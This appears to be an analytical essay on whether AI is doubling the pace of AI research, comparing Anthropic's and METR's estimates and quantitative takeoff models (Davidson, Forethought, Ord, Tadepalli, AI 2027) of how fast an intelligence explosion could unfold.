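By September 2026, Anthropic had not found that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Such a doubling is a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of its models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold has two conditions. Overall capabilities must be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must be plausibly attributable to AI automating the work rather than to compute or other inputs.

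Anthropic's published risk report in August said that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

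The two organisations' measurements hardly conflict. METR's central estimates are both below 2, at 1.9 for the total acceleration and 1.7 after removing the part due to other causes. They are consistent with Anthropic's position if the policy requires AI to produce the entire doubling. If progress has to double but AI only has to be the main reason, METR's rounded conclusion of "around twice" meets the condition. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads the policy the second way and believes Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

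The dates and measures differ as well. The August report covered models available in mid-July, while METR's data run to October and include stronger models. Anthropic's criterion compares progress in overall capabilities with the fastest earlier rate. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and compared it with the average rate over 19 months. The same recent progress would look less exceptional against a faster baseline.

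The disagreement is sharper over how much warning Anthropic should have given. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market launch that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

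### A faster pace and a rising pace

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. We can't tell from a doubled pace whether the acceleration will compound, because a one-off improvement can also double the pace for a while.

Suppose AI suddenly doubles research productivity and then stops getting better. Let λ and β both be 1, and let the rest of research effort triple each year. At first, efficiency grows twice as fast as before, but after a year it grows only 1.2 times as fast, and after two years 1.06 times, because the extra progress has used up the easier improvements. The company stays about eight months ahead of where it would have been, but its pace returns to normal.

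AI assistance that keeps improving can double the pace of progress and still be too weak to sustain that pace on its own. Suppose the three links multiply to 0.5. Each unit of progress that comes from hiring people and buying chips then improves AI assistance enough to add another half unit, which leads to another quarter, and so on. The total is two units, so progress settles at twice the pace it would have had without AI assistance. If new people and chips stop arriving, progress slows.

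With a loop of strength x, research settles at 1/(1−x) times its pace without AI. This lets us compare the three estimates if staff and compute keep growing at their usual rates.

| Estimate | Strength of the loop | Settled pace, relative to no AI assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Naam | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.1 to 1.25 times |
| METR, counting only AI's part | About 0.4 | 1.7 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
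| Self-sustaining acceleration | 1 or more | Keeps rising |

METR didn't calculate the strength of the loop, so the figure in its row is a rough conversion. The loop is stronger than 0.4 if AI assistance has improved so recently that progress is still catching up, and weaker if much of the increase was a one-off gain. On these figures, METR's central estimate suggests that Naam's range is too low, although an acceleration at the bottom of METR's range would fit it. All three estimates are below 1, so a company could double its pace and still be far from an explosion.

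The loop could still get stronger. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says recent forecasts have been too low and notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Better models also bring in money for more chips, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as a separate loop. This second loop could keep progress accelerating even if software alone couldn't, at least while companies can raise the money and build the data centres.

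But the loop could also weaken after a promising start, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". By Amdahl's law, if a training program has two parts that use equal amounts of compute and AI can improve only one of them, the whole program can become at most twice as efficient. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. If a program uses its chips at half their maximum speed, optimising it can at most double its speed, however cheap the engineers are.

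Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take expensive training runs to test. The first kind of work could produce a speedup like the one METR measured and then run out. Such a speedup doesn't show how much of the second kind remains, because a company can double its pace whether it is two years of ordinary progress away from superintelligence or two hundred.

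## How the assumptions change takeoff forecasts

A takeoff forecast needs an estimate of that distance as well as of the pace. Modellers have measured the distance in compute, in doublings of efficiency and in years of human work. Whichever unit they choose, their starting figure already depends on an assumption about how much of the research effort comes late.

### The gap between partial and full automation

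Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In the model, takeoff starts when AI could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive work, weighted by economic value, and ends when it could readily do all of it. Davidson's best guess was that the end requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as the start.

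In the model, this gap represents the work that remains. Davidson expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff and thought 100-fold was possible. The table shows how long it takes to cross gaps of different sizes at those two rates.

| Gap in effective compute | Growing 5-fold a year | Growing 100-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 6 months |
| 10,000 times | 5.7 years | 2 years |
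| 10 million times | 10 years | 3.5 years |

Davidson had reasons to consider both small and large gaps. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, yet chimpanzees perhaps couldn't do 20% of our work however much they were trained. Training a model three times as large on three times as much data takes about ten times the compute, so the gap might be only tenfold. But the gap could be very wide if AI is much better at some tasks than at others. Machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive work that people did in 1700, when most worked on farms, without coming close to doing the rest.

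He gave takeoff a 25% chance of lasting less than a year, a 50% chance of less than three years and an 80% chance of less than ten, counting from the point where AI could do 20% of all cognitive work. When he counted from the point where AI could do 20% of AI research instead, the chance of less than a year fell to 10%. He expected AI to automate research early, so it would already be speeding up its own development by the time it could do 20% of all cognitive work.

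Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that Davidson's main model wasn't designed to predict what happens after full automation. Davidson separately estimated a 65% chance that software progress would then accelerate by itself, typically raising effective compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

### Three inputs after full automation

Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied this later period in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation starts when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and it holds compute fixed from then on. Three inputs largely determine the outcome.

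| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves as soon as the AI researchers start work, compared with 2020 to 2024. One estimate gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, with σ = 1 and λ = 0.6. Thinking 30 times as fast makes progress √30, or about 5.5, times as fast, and having 30 times as many researchers adds a factor of 30^0.3, or about 2.8. Together they make progress about 15 times as fast. Surveys of researchers gave estimates of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements.

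For r, they start from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and adjust it for much the same reasons as Eth and Davidson did. Counting gains in capability doubles it, and including improvements made after initial training raises it to about 4. Accounting for fixed compute and hardware then lowers it to 1.7. They subtract another 0.5 because software will be closer to its limits by 2030. Their definition of r already includes the weight of labour, so the threshold for acceleration is still 1.

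The result depends heavily on the doubling that allows for capability. Without it, the same steps give an r of about 0.6, and progress slows from the start. As evidence for the doubling, small machine-learning experiments suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5.

The distance to the limits is even harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first AI able to automate research takes 10^28 operations to train, while a human brain performs about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. Better algorithms could then make training about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched the brain. They expect that algorithms could go well beyond that, because brains see little data for their size and spend much of their time learning things unrelated to their job. They estimate the total possible improvement at between a millionfold and 10^16-fold. Effective training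 compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they equate this range with 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

Other modellers have chosen very different limits. By default, Epoch AI's GATE model limits software to 10,000 times today's efficiency. The default limit in Davidson's 2023 model was 10^12 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider GATE's limit far too low.

In Forethought's simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software efficiency and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings between the start and the limit. If the limit is 11 factors of ten away, progress stops accelerating once software is about 70 times as efficient as at the start. Progress continues for a long time after that, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

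### Ten doublings

A simpler calculation shows how much r and the initial speed-up each matter. If AI does all the research, compute is fixed and λ is 0.6, the growth equation implies that each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient.

| β | r | Each doubling, relative to the last | Ten doublings if the first takes one month | Ten doublings if the first takes six months |
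|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 times as long | 7.5 months | 3.7 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | Equally long | 10 months | 5 years |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.11 times as long | 16.7 months | 8.3 years |

Progress accelerates in the first row (r = 1.2) and slows down in the last (r = 0.8), but the ten doublings take only a little over twice as long in the last row. Lengthening the first doubling from one month to six makes all ten take six times as long. A company whose first doubling takes one month therefore finishes in 16.7 months even if its progress keeps slowing down at r = 0.8, while one whose first doubling takes six months needs 3.7 years even if its progress keeps accelerating at r = 1.2.

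The accelerating company eventually overtakes the other, but only after about 20 doublings, when both have improved their software a millionfold. So r matters more if superintelligence is very far from human-level AI, and the initial speed-up matters more if it is fairly close. Someone who forecasts a slow takeoff because r is below 1 also has to assume either a small initial speed-up or a large gap between human-level AI and superintelligence.

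Forethought's results show the same pattern. The simulation draws its inputs at random from the ranges above and measures how much ordinary AI progress happens within a year or within four months. Software has caused about half of recent AI progress, so with compute fixed, three years of ordinary progress requires six years' worth of software progress. If r were always exactly 1, that software progress would take three years with a twofold speed-up, nine months with an eightfold one and about ten weeks with a 32-fold one.

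Fitting three years of progress into one would require a speed-up of at least 6. Based only on Forethought's range for the speed-up, the probability of this is about 60%. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for the other results, keeping r at 1 and ignoring the limits of software.

| Ordinary progress | Time allowed | Probability in Forethought's simulation | Probability from the initial speed-up alone |
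|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The feedback from better AI hardly changes the one-year probabilities, presumably because the runs that accelerate roughly cancel out those that slow down. It matters much more for short bursts, since a run with a high r can become far faster than it was at the start. But learning how much abundant labour speeds up research would help at least as much as a better estimate of r in predicting whether takeoff will fit several years of progress into one.

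Forethought's simulation could exaggerate the explosion because it switches automation on all at once. If earlier systems have already sped up progress tenfold, many of the easy gains will be gone before the simulation begins. Davidson and Houlden therefore tried a version where the boost builds up over five years. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%, but this version also starts with a higher r and more room for improvement, so the increase doesn't show that gradual automation makes takeoff faster.

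### The time each round takes

Taken literally, the first row of the ten-doublings table leads to infinite efficiency after about 15 months, because the ever shorter doublings add up to a finite time. Ord shows that this result depends on treating the feedback as continuous. In practice, the feedback comes in rounds. An AI system improves a method, the company uses the method to build a better system, and only then can the better system start the next round. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

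If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so a vertical asymptote is impossible. Suppose the level starts at 1 and each round adds the square of the current level. Over the first five rounds, the level rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and more than three million. Under the same rule in continuous time, it would reach infinity by the end of the first round.

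Growth can therefore be much faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. It reaches infinity only if the rounds shorten fast enough that their total length is finite. Halving each round is enough, since 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on add up to 2. If the rounds shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit.

A minimum generation time may make no difference at first. In the table's fastest case, the tenth doubling takes 16 days. If each generation brings one doubling and takes at least a week, the minimum has no effect until the 23rd doubling, and from then on efficiency doubles once a week. A three-month minimum would stretch the first ten doublings in the same case from seven and a half months to two and a half years.

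Ord points out that generation times differ between kinds of improvement. Rewriting the software around a finished model can take seconds, better initial training takes months, and a new generation of chip-making machines could take decades. He expects the fastest kinds of improvement to run out soon if nothing else about the model changes. He thinks that in a plausible explosion, growth would first speed up as machines replace people, then settle into an exponential at machine speed, and then level off.

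To account for the time needed to train new models, Forethought also ran a version of its simulation in which companies use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs as progress speeds up. This barely changed the probabilities. But that version assumes training runs can keep getting shorter for as long as progress accelerates, which Ord doubts.

### More labour and a wider range of tasks

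Both the growth equation and Forethought's simulation treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough mediocre researchers can always replace an excellent one. Karthik Tadepalli drops this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026). He separates efficiency gains, which let the same chips do more of the work AI can already do, from capability gains, which increase the share of research tasks AI can do.

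Neither kind of gain can sustain an acceleration alone. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run AI systems worth another 1,000. If the systems learn to do every task but get no more efficient, the company never has more than 2,000 researchers' worth of labour. If they get endlessly more efficient but can still do only some of the tasks, the people doing the rest hold everything up. In that case, total research is at most

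(1 − a)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the people could do alone, where a is the share of tasks AI can do. Here σ measures how well one research task can substitute for another, and Tadepalli sets it to 0.61. Unlimited AI labour then makes research at most 6 times as productive if AI can do half the tasks, and at most about 370 times if it can do 90%.

For progress to keep accelerating, each kind of gain needs a return above 1. Tadepalli estimates the return to efficiency the way others estimate r, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. He gets 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. For capability he gets 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The capability estimate uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. He calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the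 work that only people could do before.

The return on efficiency exceeded 1 in 56% of his 200,000 simulated cases, the return on capability in 85%, and both in 49%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of cases. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

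The capability estimate looks less secure than the efficiency estimate, because it assumes that research tasks have the same spread of lengths as 96 tasks in METR's test suite. METR built those tasks to test AI models, and nobody has a complete list of what AI researchers do. In the model, better-than-human judgement also counts only as an efficiency gain, and people always have some work left to do. The model therefore describes the approach to full automation better than what happens afterwards.

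If Tadepalli is right that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, later-stage engineering could affect takeoff more than its small individual gains suggest, as long as there is enough of it to keep efficiency doubling.

### What each view predicts

If most of the work comes before the first impressive system, as Byrnes believes, the inputs to these models hardly matter. He puts the remaining work at no more than 30 person-years, which a hundred people could do in under four months without any help from AI, ignoring the losses from working in parallel. They would finish before even an r far below 1 could slow them down. Forethought's simulation can't test this view because it assumes smooth progress within the current approach. Davidson and Houlden accept that this assumption will make it underestimate the chance of extreme outcomes.

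*AI 2027* forecasts that AI will do more than a century of human work in about a year, which requires r to be well above 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland put r at about 4. In their central example, increasing total research effort by half (0.6 doublings) makes AI research about five times as fast (2.3 doublings).

*AI 2027* uses a higher r than Forethought, mainly because it gives more weight to new capabilities. It argues that doubling r, as Davidson does, isn't enough when old methods could never have produced some new abilities. For example, it says Magnus Carlsen would never play chess as well as the best programs, even if he studied for billions of years. This is a good reason to doubt any fixed conversion from capability to efficiency, but it doesn't show how much research the next new ability will take. By a rough calculation, Forethought's simulation gives a 20% chance of an explosion faster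 than the *AI 2027* median.

A sceptic who thinks experiments limit progress can accept the same λ and β and still forecast a takeoff many times longer. In the ten-doublings table, every gain in efficiency adds useful labour. Suppose instead that a shortage of experiment compute limits research to twice its old pace, however many researchers there are, and that experiments don't need less compute as algorithms improve. The first doubling then takes three months instead of six. Each later one takes 2^β times as long as the one before, as it would for a human team of fixed size. With β = 0.5, ten doublings take about 19 years, compared with 7.5 months in the table.

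Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett hold a similar view. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Erdil and Barnett expect r to be near or below 1 once they account for experiments and data, and to fall soon if it starts above 1. They expect software alone to improve efficiency less than tenfold. A tenfold gain is about one year of recent growth in effective compute. Under the sceptic's assumptions above, it takes about 16 months. Later progress would depend on how fast companies can add chips, which all these calculations hold fixed.

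Forethought's simulation assumes that experiments aren't a hard limit. It sets σ to 1, so more labour always helps, and its lowest initial speed-up is twofold. The 57% chance of three years' progress in one year therefore applies only if that assumption holds.

### What the AI 2027 forecasters expect now

*AI 2027* describes a faster takeoff than its supplement predicted. In the scenario, nine months pass between the first superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence in December. In the supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast for this gap was 13 months, assuming that the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027 and that training compute stopped growing. Their 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100.

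Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also estimated how long the first two steps would take. They expected the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher to take 0.55 years instead of 0.3, and the next step to take a year instead of 0.3. Only three or four people answered. They still expected AI to take less than two years for a process that takes human researchers decades.

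Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's start date matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing, but that Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published. The team still considered 2027 close to the most likely single year. A year can be the most likely one even if the event will probably happen later, because the remaining probability is spread over many years.

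Since then, the forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. They now forecast when AI will reach a milestone they call Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group's timelines had shortened slightly again.

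Kokotajlo's April median is therefore a little over a year later than the date in *AI 2027*, and Lifland's is more than three years later. The real delay may be longer, because the milestones differ. A superhuman coder has to work 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer, and a company might prefer AI to its engineers well before that. If takeoff then took 13 months, as Kokotajlo and Lifland previously forecast, superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029 on Kokotajlo's date and in mid-2031 on Lifland's. They have replaced the model behind the 13-month figure, so this calculation only shows how much the start date matters.

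Automating research sooner may also make takeoff faster. In Davidson's 2023 model, the chance of going from 20% to full automation in less than a year was 25% when he assumed that full automation would need about 10^36 operations of training with 2020 algorithms. It rose to 40% when he assumed 10^31. If full automation is hard, some tasks are probably much harder for AI than others, so the gap between 20% and full automation is wider. Companies will also have used up more of the easy ways to grow, such as buying a larger share of the world's chips.
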